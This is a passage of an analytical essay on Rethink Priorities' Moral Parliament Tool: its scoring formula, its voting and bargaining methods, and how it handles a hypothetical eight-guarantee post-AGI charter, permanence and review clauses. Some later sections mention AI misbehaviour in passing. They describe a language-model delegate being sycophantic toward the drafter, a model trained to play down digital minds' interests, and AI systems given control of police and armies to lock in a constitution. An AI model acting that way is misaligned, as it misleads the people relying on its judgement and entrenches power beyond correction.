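The tool uses numbers to describe each moral view, or worldview, on five normative dimensions. Rethink Priorities chose these dimensions to cover ways in which moral views differ: who benefits, whether they exist yet, whether the effect adds something good or prevents something bad, what kind of value is at stake, and how much risk is acceptable. A weight of 1 means full importance and 0 means none. The built-in Kantian worldview, for instance, gives full weight to humans and none to other animals, and gives weight to justice but none to pleasure and pain.

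The launch version has 19 hypothetical projects, including a tuberculosis programme, a shrimp welfare group and a charity called Artists without Borders. Each has a scale, which is how much good it would probably do if it succeeded and somebody fully valued everything it did. The user also enters what share of the benefit goes to each category, such as 90 per cent to humans and 10 per cent to birds and mammals. For each dimension, the tool multiplies every share by the worldview's weight for that category and adds the results. It then multiplies the totals for all the dimensions together:

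Score = scale × (sum of share × weight on the first dimension) × (sum of share × weight on the second) × …

Clatterbuck, Fischer and colleagues published all the numbers for a health care version of the tool, so anyone can check the method. *Moral Parliament Tool for Allocating Healthcare Resources* compares responses to COVID-19 using six worldviews and six dimensions, and gives every project the same scale. Its Libertarian worldview gives adults a weight of 1 and children and the elderly 0.18 each. Vaccine outreach sends 30 per cent of its benefits to children, 60 per cent to adults and 10 per cent to the elderly, so its total for age is 0.054 + 0.6 + 0.018 = 0.672.

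| Dimension | Vaccine outreach | Mask mandates |
|---|---|---|
| Worse-off or better-off people | 1 | 1 |
| Present or future people | 1 | 1 |
| Incremental or systemic change | 1 | 1 |
| Age | 0.672 | 0.508 |
| Saving or improving lives | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Autonomy or well-being | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| Product | 0.206 | 0.016 |

The result fits the paper's remark that the Libertarian favours vaccine outreach and strongly disfavours mask mandates. Clatterbuck and colleagues describe the dimensions as "additive", but adding the six rows would give the two projects similar totals, 4.88 and 4.34.

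Because of the multiplication, someone who cares about every kind of being gives high scores to many projects, while someone who cares only about living humans gives high scores to few. Under expected choiceworthiness, a broad worldview therefore affects the average more than a narrow one with the same number of seats.

The original version also has a risk profile, which lists the chances that a project does nothing, does far better than expected or backfires. Suppose a guarantee has a 70 per cent chance of working, a 20 per cent chance of doing nothing and a 10 per cent chance of doing equal harm. For a risk-neutral worldview, the multiplier on scale is 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6. For one that gives harm triple weight, it is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. Clatterbuck and colleagues left risk out of the health care version because few of their projects could backfire badly. A charter that nobody can repeal could,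 so it needs the original version.

### How the delegates divide the money

Most of the tool's methods choose among all the ways to spend the whole budget in increments of a set size. By default, Rethink Priorities assumes diminishing returns and bases a grant's value on the square root of its size, so four times as much money does twice as much good.

Approval voting then picks the division that the most delegates approve. The default standard is lenient, since a delegate approves any division worth at least 80 per cent of their ideal. Suppose a delegate scores one project at 100 and another at 50, and values a grant at the project's score times the square root of the grant's share of the budget. The ideal division gives 80 per cent to the first project and 20 per cent to the second, and is worth about 112. The reverse division is worth about 89, or 80 per cent of the ideal, so the delegate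 approves that too.

Approval voting also ignores how much delegates like the options they approve of. If half of them approve of option A as merely acceptable and 45 per cent approve of option B as by far the best, A wins. Ranked choice voting, which repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest first choices and moves its votes to the next choice, can reject an option that every delegate ranks second. If delegates split their first choices among seven other options, that option is eliminated first.

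Under the Moral Marketplace method, each worldview spends its own share of the budget as it likes. Nash bargaining starts from that result and changes it only if every worldview gains. Rethink Priorities says such bargains are somewhat rare in the tool, and an example shows why. Suppose two delegates have $100 each and returns do not diminish. One values $100 for A at 10 points, the other values $100 for C at 10, and neither cares about the other's favourite. Both value $100 for B at 6. If they pool their money on B, each gets 12 points instead of 10. If they valued B at 4, each would get 8, so they would refuse. A compromise therefore has to be more than half as good as each side's favourite.

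The tool cannot model bargains that stretch over time, such as wagers. Rethink Priorities expects wagers to be among the most common bargains between moral views, because the parties don't need to like each other's projects. For example, a delegate who worries about the distant future might take more money now in return for giving up money later if rapid progress in AI doesn't happen. The parties to such a bet must disagree about the facts or about risk, but delegates in one person's parliament would normally share that person's beliefs about the facts.

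### What the tool recommended to effective altruists

For the launch, Rethink Priorities built a parliament to represent the effective altruism movement. In a 2019 survey of the movement, about 67 per cent of respondents identified most with utilitarian consequentialism, 12 per cent with other kinds of consequentialism, 8 per cent with virtue ethics and 3.5 per cent with deontology. A quarter of the utilitarians leaned towards negative utilitarianism, which values avoiding suffering but not pleasure. Two thirds of the delegates were therefore utilitarians of some kind. Many of the remaining seats went to egalitarians, to represent people who focus on the treatment of animals.

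The delegates divided a budget among nine projects, three each for global health, animal welfare and global catastrophic risks.

| Method | What the parliament funded |
|---|---|
| My Favourite Theory | Mainly work on catastrophic risks |
| Expected choiceworthiness | Shrimp welfare and AI |
| Ranked choice voting | Shrimp welfare alone |
| Approval voting | A mixture, with little for standard global health projects |
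| Moral Marketplace and Nash bargaining | The widest spread of projects |

Ranked choice could fund only one project, because delegates using that method in the tool vote on projects instead of divisions of the budget. The rest of the variation comes from the methods themselves. In a later question-and-answer session, a member of the Rethink Priorities team said that choosing between them depended on "what kind of community we want to be". That is a reasonable answer for a movement, but someone drafting a charter alone has no community to consult.

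The parliament's contents also allowed little disagreement about some facts. Rethink Priorities concluded that, given the moral views popular among effective altruists, factual uncertainties mattered at least as much as moral ones. A user who raises the scale of Artists without Borders far enough can make it the top choice of almost every worldview except negative utilitarianism.

The clearest test involved the Cassandra Fund, a hypothetical project that raises public awareness of existential threats to get safety laws passed. Its default scale is more than a thousand times that of the tuberculosis programme and more than ten times that of shrimp welfare. In a parliament with equal seats for all worldviews, it still did poorly under expected choiceworthiness, Nash bargaining and approval voting. When Rethink Priorities multiplied its scale by ten, the first two methods favoured it, but approval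 voting did not. The length and happiness of the future do not affect its score under a worldview that counts only people alive today.

The health care parliament in *A Moral Parliament Tool for Navigating Bioethical Disagreements* (Clatterbuck, 2025) gave similarly varied results. With equal seats and no diminishing returns, expected choiceworthiness gave the entire COVID-19 budget to vaccine research, because it scored so highly under two of the six worldviews. Approval voting split the budget between vaccine research and vaccine outreach, though only half the delegates approved of that division. With diminishing returns, expected choiceworthiness gave vaccine projects only a slight majority of the money.

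These results don't establish which method is right. But the choice of method changed how most of the budget was allocated, even though each team had all the numbers and was not deciding on a permanent law.

### Loading the suffering ban

The drafter can enter a charter item as if it were a charity. Suppose the suffering ban has a scale of 100, with 10 per cent of the benefit going to humans, 30 per cent to animals and 60 per cent to digital minds. The original tool has no category for digital minds, so the drafter must add one and fill in a number for every worldview and every project.

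If the human-centred worldview gives humans a weight of 1, animals 0.2 and digital minds 0.05, the ban's score is:

100 × (0.1 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.05) = 19

In the worked example, the human-centred delegates score the ban at −2. The tool gives it a positive score because the drafter has entered only its benefits, and caring little about a benefit doesn't make its score negative. The delegates object to higher meat prices, inspections and limits on human projects, which the drafter has not yet entered. If the drafter entered only the benefits of all eight guarantees, no worldview would score any of them below zero, and every item would pass unanimously.

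A negative weight on digital minds would make the human-centred delegates pleased when a digital mind suffers, which is a much nastier view than the one they are supposed to represent. It is therefore a poor way to get a negative score, although any weight below about −0.27 would produce one if the other weights stayed the same.

Clatterbuck and colleagues use another method for mask mandates. They give mandates a share of −0.2 for autonomy and 1.2 for well-being, so that the shares still add up to 1. The Libertarian, who weights autonomy at 1 and well-being at 0.2, then scores mandates at −0.2 + 0.24 = 0.04. Mandates are the Libertarian's least favourite project, but the score is still positive. It would be negative only for somebody who cared more than six times as much about autonomy as about well-being. Worse, entering the harm to autonomy makes mandates look better to the Utilitarian,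 who gives autonomy no weight and scores them at 1.2, compared with 1 for a project with no effect on autonomy.

Multiplication can also make two harms count as a benefit. If a project has negative totals on two dimensions, say −0.1 and −0.2, their product is +0.02.

The safest way to enter an objection is as a separate effect, which the tool allows for projects that affect different groups differently. The drafter could add a burden on humans, with its own scale, and subtract it. To compare the result with the worked example, the drafter can treat 100 points in the tool as 10 in the table of scores. The human-centred score of −2 then corresponds to −20 in the tool, which requires a burden of 39, because 19 − 39 = −20.

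| Worldview | Weights for humans, animals and digital minds | Benefit | Burden | Result on the −10 to +10 scale | Score in the worked example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-centred | 1, 0.2, 0.05 | 19 | 39 | −2.0 | −2 |
| Kantian | 1, 0, 0.65 | 49 | 39 | +1.0 | +1 |
| Total utilitarian | 1, 1, 1 | 100 | 39 | +6.1 | +3 |
| Suffering-focused | 1, 1, 1 | 100 | 0 | +10.0 | +10 |
| Egalitarian | 1, 1, 1 | 100 | 39 | +6.1 | +7 |

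The burden of 39 and the Kantian weight of 0.65 are the values that make the first two rows match. The suffering-focused delegates ignore the burden because higher prices and inspections are not severe suffering. The utilitarian result is twice the score in the worked example, but all five results have the same signs as in that example.

The Kantian row differs from the tool's built-in Kantian worldview, which gives no weight to relief from pain. If the drafter entered the ban purely as relief from pain, the built-in worldview's score for it would be 0 on the dimension for kinds of value, and therefore 0 overall, whatever weight digital minds had. To get a nonzero score, the drafter would have to describe part of the ban's benefit as justice.

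Another problem arises when the drafter adds a dimension for time. Suppose 40 per cent of the ban's benefits go to beings alive now and 60 per cent to future ones, and the human-centred worldview counts future beings at half weight. The multiplier for time is 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7, which cuts the benefit from 19 to 13.3. But if the humans and animals are all alive now and the digital minds all come later, the discount should affect only the digital minds, and the correct figure is 10 + 6 + 1.5 = 17.5. The formula assumes that every group has the same mix of present and future members, which is unlikely for a ban that mostly protects minds nobody has built yet.

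### What a budget cannot represent

Most of the tool's methods would divide the budget, funding a little survival and a little human rule, but a guarantee either passes or fails. The tool also requires the entire budget to be spent, so a parliament that disliked all eight items would still have to fund at least one. A drafter could get round this by adding an empty project with a scale of zero, which would represent leaving the matter to ordinary politics. The drafter could then run the tool eight times, each time using ranked choice between one guarantee and the empty project, which would amount to a separate vote on each guarantee.

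The tool cannot require a two-thirds majority. Its "voting threshold" setting controls how much a delegate must like an option before approving it, not how many delegates must approve.

Linked guarantees also cause problems because the tool scores each project independently. The drafter could enter the suffering ban and the expansion share together as a third project, but would then have to stop the parliament from funding both the pair and its parts.

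The tool's bargains cannot reproduce the main deal between the utilitarians and the Kantians, because each worldview in the tool controls a share of the budget instead of votes. The utilitarians could spend their 30 per cent on space without anyone's agreement, but in a parliament they have to negotiate for space.

Rethink Priorities shares the worry that scores misrepresent duty-based theories. Its launch post says that deontologists may also behave differently from consequentialists in a parliament. Clatterbuck and colleagues add that absolute prohibitions, such as a ban on violating rights, should not be treated as simple subtractions from a score. They find other philosophers' work on fitting duties into a numerical framework promising, but have not built it into the tool. This is a serious gap for a charter, since liberty and digital standing are both prohibitions and Kantians have a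 quarter of the seats.

### Using the tool's methods on whole charters

A drafter can use the tool's voting methods without its budget. Each of the 256 possible charters becomes one option, and a delegate values it at the sum of their theory's scores for the items in it. Entering all 256 as projects in a spreadsheet would be tedious, but a short calculation gives the results.

Under approval voting with the default threshold of 80 per cent, each bloc approves any charter worth at least 80 per cent of what its ideal charter is worth to it. The utilitarians therefore need 17.6 of 22 points, the Kantians 28.8 of 36 and the egalitarians 27.2 of 34. A charter of the first seven items is worth 20, 35 and 31 points to these three blocs, so it gets 65 approvals, more than any other charter. The human-centred delegates need 32 of 40 points, which they can reach only if the charter includes human rule,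 but neither the utilitarians nor the Kantians approve any charter that includes it.

If delegates approve any charter worth at least 60 per cent of their ideal, the winning charter drops digital standing but keeps the expansion share, and 90 delegates approve it. If the threshold is 50 per cent, all 100 delegates approve a charter with only survival, the material minimum, the power limit and the suffering ban.

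Under ranked choice, the first six items start with 35 first-choice votes, from the Kantians and egalitarians. The utilitarian charter has 30, the human-centred charter 25 and the suffering-focused charter 10. The suffering-focused charter is eliminated first, then the human-centred charter. Both sets of votes transfer to the first six items, which win by 70 to 30.

Another of the tool's methods, maximin, ignores the number of seats and picks the option whose lowest score from any worldview is highest. It leaves out the liberty guarantee, because the utilitarians are then the worst-off theory and would lose a point if it were included, even though sixty delegates want it and the Kantians value it at ten points.

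| Method | Liberty | Digital standing | Expansion share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval at 80 per cent | in | in | in |
| Approval at 60 per cent | in | out | in |
| Approval at 50 per cent | out | out | out |
| Ranked choice | in | in | out |
| Maximin | out | in | out |

All five charters include survival, the material minimum, the power limit and the suffering ban, and none includes human rule. Whether a charter includes the other three guarantees depends on the method, and under approval voting it also depends on a percentage that the user of the tool can adjust. Nobody could defend 80 per cent over 60 as the right standard for a permanent law, so approval voting is a poor way to choose a charter, though it may suit a donor who can choose again next year.

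### Where the tool helps

The tool separates values from facts, which is its best feature for a drafter. Worldviews hold the moral weights, and projects hold the factual estimates. Clatterbuck and colleagues want the public to supply the weights and experts to supply the estimates. The forty scores in the worked example mix values and facts, so one delegate could assume that space settlement will be peaceful while another assumes that it will be cruel.

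Suppose a surviving humanity would produce 90 units of happiness and 10 of suffering. The utilitarians score survival at 80, and delegates who count only suffering score it at −10. If new evidence raises the estimate of suffering to 20 units, the drafter changes that one number, and the scores become 70 and −20.

The drafter can also vary an estimate to find where the result changes. With the weights used above, the suffering ban has unanimous support if its burden on humans is below 19. Between 19 and 49, the human-centred delegates oppose it, and it passes with 75 votes. Above 49, the Kantians oppose it as well, and it fails with 50 votes. The ban therefore passes whether the burden is 25 or 40, but fails if it is 60.

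Enforcing guarantees costs money, so once a charter exists, the tool could also be used to allocate a budget among them, as it was designed to do. Suppose the charter has the five items that pass in separate votes, and the drafter uses the scores in the worked example with square-root returns. The percentages below were calculated by hand using the tool's rules, then rounded.

| Item | Expected choiceworthiness | Moral Marketplace | My Favourite Theory |
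|---|---|---|---|
| Survival | 38% | 39% | 72% |
| Material minimum | 20% | 14% | 2% |
| Power limit | 18% | 12% | 8% |
| Liberty | 18% | 18% | 0% |
| Suffering ban | 5% | 17% | 18% |

The suffering ban gets about three times as much under Moral Marketplace as under expected choiceworthiness, because the suffering-focused delegates spend 91 per cent of their share on it. One possible compromise gives survival 50 per cent, the material minimum and the power limit 12 each, and liberty and the suffering ban 13 each. Every bloc except the suffering-focused delegates then gets at least 80 per cent of its ideal value. No division could win those delegates over without losing the utilitarians, because the utilitarians want far more spent on survival.

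A real enforcement budget would need new scores. Those in the worked example measure how much a guarantee is worth, not how much good another million dollars of enforcement would do, and feeding everyone probably costs more than protecting freedom of conscience. But an error in a budget is easier to correct than an error in a charter, so budgeting seems the right place to use software whose answers depend so much on its settings.

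### Language models as delegates

Rethink Priorities' staff spent many hours discussing which numbers to assign to worldviews and projects, and found it difficult to agree even though the tool was mainly for teaching. Language models could perhaps do some of this work or act as the delegates themselves. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, proposed an automated moral parliament in 2023.

Researchers had already built simpler automated delegates. Clatterbuck and colleagues describe how Lee and others (2019) asked people to choose between pairs of options for distributing donated food, trained a model of each person's values on the answers, and let the models vote. The models predicted new choices better than rules the participants had written themselves, and the participants preferred the models. A drafter who cannot say how many seats Kantian ethics deserves might likewise do better by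 judging a series of cases. Clatterbuck and colleagues think such comparisons may be much harder to design for general moral outlooks than for a single decision, and suggest that a language model might instead match people to worldviews through conversation.

In 2025, Sydney Levine and colleagues proposed resource-rational contractualism, in which an AI system approximates the agreement that the people affected would reach, using shortcuts that give up some accuracy to save effort. A permanent charter would justify a full simulated negotiation, unlike most everyday decisions, because its drafters make the decision once and can use a great deal of computing power on it.

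*The Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* describes an experiment in which several language models discuss moral dilemmas. The dilemmas come from the Moral Machine, a survey that asked people whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. Each model first votes in private. The models then take turns explaining, disputing or revising their votes until they all agree or none changes position. The experimenters compare the group's final decision with the preferences of the survey respondents, who most strongly favoured saving more lives, humans over animals, and the young.

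That design differs from a moral parliament in two ways. Delegates in a parliament bargain without changing their views, whereas a discussion that ends in consensus may have worn down the minority. If the suffering-focused delegates adopted the majority's opinion on space, the drafter would lose the view that their ten seats were meant to represent. Agreement with public preferences is also the wrong measure of success for a delegate of total utilitarianism, who should often disagree with the public.

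*From Delegates to Trustees* (2025) asks whether an AI system that represents a person should act as a delegate, mirroring the person's expressed preferences, or as a trustee, using judgement about the person's interests. The paper connects this choice with sycophancy, the tendency of language models to tell users what they want to hear. A moral theory has no expressed preferences about deleting digital minds, so a model representing the theory has to act more like a trustee, even though moral parliaments call it a delegate. It must work out what the theory implies, and a sycophantic model might reach whatever conclusion the drafter seems to want.

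Small errors would matter because some votes depend on scores close to zero. Suppose a language model plays the utilitarian delegates and gives digital standing an average score of −1, with a standard deviation of 2 points across different wordings of the question. If the errors follow a bell curve, a single run has about a 31 per cent chance of giving a positive score, and so passing digital standing. Averaging 16 independent runs cuts the chance of a positive score to about 2 per cent.

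Averaging the 16 runs does not remove a bias they all share. If a company had trained the model to play down the interests of digital minds, every run would lean the same way. Using models from several companies would help only if their training differed on that point. The drafter should therefore ask human supporters of each theory to check the scores that decide a vote, starting with the utilitarian score for digital standing and the Kantian score for the suffering ban.

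## Whether the parliament can change its mind later

A permanent guarantee binds every later parliament, including those whose credences differ from those of the parliament that voted for it. Constitutions have never been permanent, because the people who write them die and their successors amend or ignore them. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) explains how AGI could change that. A dominant power could train an AI system to enforce a constitution, give it control of the police and the army, and store copies of it in several places. As the enforcing systems learned and changed, the original could be reloaded to check that they still had the same goals. Forethought compares this to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the American constitution. Two rival countries could similarly bind themselves to a treaty if each could verify that the other's military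 AI would obey it.

### What permanence is worth

Suppose a later drafter, or the same drafter after more thought, holds a second sitting. The new parliament is equally likely to be any of the five in which one theory has 60 seats and the others have ten each. It votes on each item separately. For now, assume it can keep or repeal the guarantees it inherits but cannot add any.

In each of the five cases, a different theory holds 60 seats and wins every vote, so a guarantee survives only if that theory scores it above zero. For a Kantian, a permanent guarantee of liberty is worth 10 points. If a later parliament can repeal it, it survives in three of the five cases and is worth only 6, so permanence adds 4 points. This assumes that the time before the second sitting is too short to matter.

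| Item | Cases in which it survives | Utilitarian | Kantian | Human-centred | Suffering-focused | Egalitarian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survival | 4 of 5 | +1.2 | +1.6 | +2.0 | −1.0 | +0.8 |
| Material minimum | 5 of 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Power limit | 5 of 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Liberty | 3 of 5 | −0.4 | +4.0 | +3.2 | −0.8 | +1.2 |
| Suffering ban | 4 of 5 | +0.6 | +0.2 | −0.4 | +2.0 | +1.4 |
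| Digital standing | 3 of 5 | −0.4 | +2.4 | −2.8 | +1.6 | +2.0 |
| Expansion share | 1 of 5 | +8.0 | −0.8 | −1.6 | −8.0 | −2.4 |
| Human rule | 1 of 5 | −8.0 | −6.4 | +7.2 | −0.8 | −2.4 |

The last five columns show what each theory gains or loses if the item is permanent instead of repealable. Permanence adds nothing to the two guarantees that every theory supports, and it adds the most to the two that only one theory wants. The delegates with the strongest interest in a permanent charter are those who expect to lose the argument later, which is a reason to be suspicious of their support for it.

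Delegates can also trade over permanence. Suppose an ordinary guarantee needs a simple majority and a permanent one needs 67 votes. With the baseline seats, liberty gets 60 votes, so it passes but stays open to repeal. The Kantians could offer to vote for a repealable expansion share, worth 2 points to the utilitarians, if the utilitarians voted to make liberty permanent. The Kantians would gain 4 points and lose 0.2, and the utilitarians would gain 2 and lose 0.4. The suffering-focused delegates would do better to supply the missing votes themselves, as they would when every guarantee needs two thirds, because they would lose 0.8 points instead of 2.8.

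### One sitting or many

Later sittings again raise Newberry and Ord's worry that decisions taken one at a time can add up to something every theory dislikes. Suppose three theories with equal seats consider three guarantees, one a year. Each guarantee is worth 5 points to one theory and −1 to the other two, and a different theory benefits each time. Every guarantee fails by two votes to one, although passing all three would have left each theory 3 points better off.

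Promises made in one year and kept in the next would solve this, but Newberry and Ord's parliament doesn't persist between decisions; it appears mid-session whenever a hard one comes up. Even if the drafter made promises carry over, credences could change in the meantime. A theory might make a concession in the first year, and its partner might lose most of its seats by the second.

The alternative is to decide everything in one sitting. That is easy enough when choosing among the 256 possible charters. But a plan that also settled how nine later parliaments would vote on the same eight items would be one of 2^80 combinations, or about a million billion billion, and this count leaves out plans in which each vote depends on what the drafter has learned by then.

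Newberry and Ord recommend convening the parliament where common sense suggests it, for decisions with serious moral stakes and fairly clear options. They leave the question of when to repeal a policy for later work. The first parliament to pass a permanent charter would settle that question for all later parliaments, because they could not repeal it.

### Parliaments that choose their successors

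A majority might also change who sits in the next parliament. In a LessWrong discussion about formalising the method, participants imagined an AI whose values are set by the votes of delegates from several moral theories. The AI is about to build a more powerful successor, and one proposal is to have the successor represent only some of the theories. Delegates of those theories vote for the proposal and the others vote against it, so any majority can permanently exclude the minority. The participants called this the problem of ensemble stability.

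In the worked example, the utilitarians and Kantians together hold 55 seats. They could vote for a successor parliament with no other members, which would protect their deal over digital standing and the expansion share from any counter-offer. But if both blocs kept their seats, the utilitarians would hold 30 of the 55 and win every vote. The utilitarians would drop liberty and digital standing, leaving the Kantians with 19 points, compared with 30 from the five items that pass in separate votes. They could then exclude the Kantians. A Kantian who foresaw this would insist on equal seats or refuse to join.

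The LessWrong participants looked for a voting rule that never rewards exclusion but did not find one. A special rule for votes about successors would be hard to define without loopholes, because a majority can get nearly the same result by promising to vote as a bloc forever. Delegates could also agree, before they know which exclusions will come up, never to support one. Most would have good reason to agree, but a bloc that expected it could shut out its opponents first might not.

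A vote cannot remove a theory from a person's parliament as long as the seats follow that person's credences. But Forethought's essay on path-dependence points out that people may eventually be able to edit their own beliefs, and that a zealot might choose to become unshakeably certain of a religion. People may also be able to choose the preferences of the next generation, most of whom could be digital. None of the eight items forbids either. Liberty protects freedom of conscience, which arguably includes the freedom to make one's own beliefs unchangeable.

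Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) suggests that countries running a joint AGI project should have fixed voting weights, because under one person, one vote, a country could take control by creating digital citizens faster than the others. Fixed weights make sense there, but in a moral parliament they would stop good arguments from ever changing the result.

### The case for committing early

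Some agreements may be possible only while nobody knows who will hold power, so waiting could mean losing the chance to make them. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) gives a simple model with the United States and China. In it, one country will gain a decisive advantage and control 10,000 units of resources, and the other will be left with 1. Each country values resources by order of magnitude, so going from 10 to 100 units is worth as much to it as going from 100 to 1,000.

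At even odds, each country values the gamble the same as a guaranteed 100 units, so an agreement to take 5,000 each is far better for both. A deal needs to give them only 200 units in total to match the gamble, which leaves a surplus of 9,800 to share. The surplus falls to 6,016 if one country is 90 per cent likely to win, and to 879 if it is 99 per cent likely.

Delay tends to reduce the surplus. Suppose the odds are even today and new information will move them, with equal probability, to 90 per cent for one country or 90 per cent for the other. The surplus will then be 6,016 either way. Forethought proves the general result, which holds even when one side is already ahead. Today's best estimate of the odds is also the best forecast of tomorrow's, and uncertainty about where they will move lowers the expected surplus.

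The paper applies similar reasoning to moral questions. Ava gives a 10 per cent chance that total utilitarianism or something like it is correct, and thinks resources would do 100 times as much good if it is. Ben values resources equally either way, and each starts with 50 units. Ben agrees to give Ava all 50 of his units if the view proves correct, and she agrees to give him 6 of hers if it does not. Ben's expected holding rises from 50 to 50.4, and the value Ava expects rises from 545 to about 1,040. Once they know the answer, whoever would have to hand over units has no reason to trade. Forethought suggests that an AI model both parties trust could judge the question at an agreed date.

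A charter could use the same device by reserving the expansion share only if an agreed inquiry comes to favour total utilitarianism. The utilitarian delegates would expect the inquiry to support them, while the suffering-focused delegates, who think utilitarianism is false, would expect the condition to fail. Both might therefore accept terms they would reject if the share were unconditional. The inquiry is the weak point, because neither bloc should trust a judge whose training the other had influenced.

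The argument for haste is stronger for some guarantees than for others. The power limit may have to pass early or never, because a faction that already knows it will win has no reason to accept it. All five later parliaments also keep the limit, so the delegates risk little by making it permanent now. The case for acting early on digital standing is weaker, because its value depends mainly on what digital minds are like and what they are owed, and people will know more about both if they wait. But by then, companies that own digital minds may be powerful enough to block the guarantee.

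### The case for temporary commitments

Forethought's paper gives the main objection to its own proposal, that people may commit themselves before they are wise enough. It distinguishes this from ordinary bad luck, such as insuring a house that never burns down, which loses money but is not a mistake. Someone who signs away a claim to the stars because they cannot imagine what they would do with it may later see that their reasoning was bad from the start. In the 1990s, the Russian government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth. Most people sold theirs almost immediately for trivial sums, and a small group of insiders became extremely rich.

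The paper proposes guardrails, including tests of whether people understand what they are signing and a cap of perhaps 10 per cent on how much of their future resources anyone can stake. The parties could also agree to cancel a deal if a later AI model judged that it had been badly conceived. Owen Cotton-Barratt wondered whether this last idea could replace the detailed terms, with the parties fixing only general principles of exchange and trusting wiser people to interpret them later. He was commenting on *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* (finm 2026), the forum post that announced the paper.

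The worked example already does a little of this, because digital standing leaves the test of moral status for people to agree on later. That helps if they are wiser by then, but it also lets them choose a test that nothing can pass.

The simplest alternative is a commitment that expires. Forethought's essay on improving the future favours laws that lapse unless legislators renew them, and suggests a period such as 20 years. The period could also be a fixed amount of computation, which would make sense if AI packed centuries of thought into a few years. Thomas Jefferson told James Madison that every constitution and every law naturally expires after 19 years, because the earth "belongs always to the living generation". Intelsat, which built the first global satellite communications network, began as an international project under interim agreements. Its members started negotiating definitive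 agreements after five years, and these came into force four years later. According to the essay, the temporary terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

MacAskill (2025), in *Bootstrapping to viatopia*, imagines the leading AI country calling a worldwide convention with one month to write a constitution for the world after AGI. If a month proved too short, the delegates could adopt a temporary constitution for a year and then renegotiate, and go on doing so for as long as they needed. ("Viatopia" is his word for a society on course for a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be.)

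The same post describes how this can go wrong. A government sure of holding power for 10 years might use them to secure another 20, and use those to secure another 40. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". One commenter objected that his convention could follow the same path, locking the world in for a month, then a year, then longer. The two cases differ in whether the people in charge at each renewal could still lose, which an expiry date does not ensure.

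Another weakness of temporary deals, according to Forethought's paper, is that if one party has grown much stronger by the renewal date, it can dictate the new terms, and the weaker party loses most of what the original deal was meant to protect. If both parties anticipate the renewal, they may race for a better bargaining position, and the deal may collapse early. Still, an expiry date can make an agreement possible. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 allowed for a review after 30 years, partly because the signatories did not know what Antarctica's resources would turn out to be worth.

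### A ninth item

The drafter could put the question to the parliament by adding a review clause: "Every twenty years, a new parliament votes again on all eight guarantees, including those that failed." The first parliament's choices would then be binding for only twenty years, and its delegates would have to predict what later parliaments will do.

A delegate's attitude depends on why credences change. If credences merely drift with fashion, each of the five later parliaments is equally likely, whichever theory is true. But credences may respond to good arguments. Suppose the drafter starts with equal credence in all five theories and is a good judge, so that a theory with 60 seats is true 60 per cent of the time. The Kantian delegates take Kantian ethics to be true, so they expect Kantians to lead the later parliament in 60 per cent of cases and each of the other theories to lead it in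 10 per cent. The other delegates reason the same way about their own theories.

| Charter | Utilitarian | Kantian | Human-centred | Suffering-focused | Egalitarian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First five items, permanent | 11 | 30 | 29 | 7 | 29 |
| Review clause, credences drift | 9.0 | 26.0 | 21.4 | 7.0 | 27.4 |
| Review clause, credences follow the truth | 15.5 | 31.0 | 30.7 | 12.5 | 30.7 |
| The same, starting from the baseline credences | 18.4 | 31.5 | 34.5 | 1.7 | 25.1 |

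If credences drift, four theories lose from the clause and the suffering-focused delegates are indifferent, so nobody votes for it. The clause passes unanimously if credences follow the truth, because all five theories gain. In the baseline parliament, it gets a majority once delegates think the true theory would lead the later parliament more than 52 per cent of the time. At 50 per cent, the utilitarians, suffering-focused delegates and egalitarians already support it, but they hold exactly 50 seats and need the Kantians for a majority.

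The last row reflects that drafters who expect to learn cannot also expect to become more egalitarian. If they did, they would already have changed their minds. Their later credences should on average equal today's, which is the principle Forethought applies to the odds between two countries. With parliaments of the 60-seat kind, later credences average to the baseline only if the utilitarians lead in 40 per cent of cases, the Kantians and human-centred delegates in 30 per cent each, and the other two theories never. The clause then passes by 80 votes to 20. The suffering-focused and egalitarian delegates oppose it because they will never lead a later parliament and they do well under the current charter.

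The order of the votes also matters. If the utilitarians and Kantians have already made their deal, the permanent charter has seven items and is worth 20, 35, 20, 1 and 31 points to the five theories, in the order of the table. The clause then loses by 65 votes to 35 under all three assumptions, because it would put the gains of the utilitarians, Kantians and egalitarians at risk. Only the human-centred and suffering-focused delegates, who lost from the deal, want another vote. A drafter who favours review should therefore settle the clause first, before any bloc knows what it would have to defend.

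Exemptions could undo the review clause. Supporters of a guarantee would rather have it exempt from review, so if delegates vote on exemptions one at a time, the majorities that passed the first five items can exempt all five. Later parliaments could then add guarantees but never remove any. If each addition also became permanent, the charter would accumulate every guarantee that any parliament had passed. If credences drift, human rule has a 1 in 5 chance of passing at each review, and so about a 67 per cent chance of becoming permanent within five reviews, although 75 of the 100 delegates oppose it today.

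The survival guarantee still has a good claim to be exempt from review. If a parliament led by the suffering-focused delegates repealed it and somebody then ended humanity, nobody would be left to hold the next review. With a 1 in 5 chance of repeal each time, the guarantee has only about a 33 per cent chance of lasting through five reviews. Exempting it would get 90 votes. The power limit deserves an exemption too, because a faction with a monopoly of force could cancel the reviews. The case for exempting liberty is less clear. Its loss could also be permanent, but it has only 60 supporters in the parliament, too few for drafters to be confident that later people will agree.
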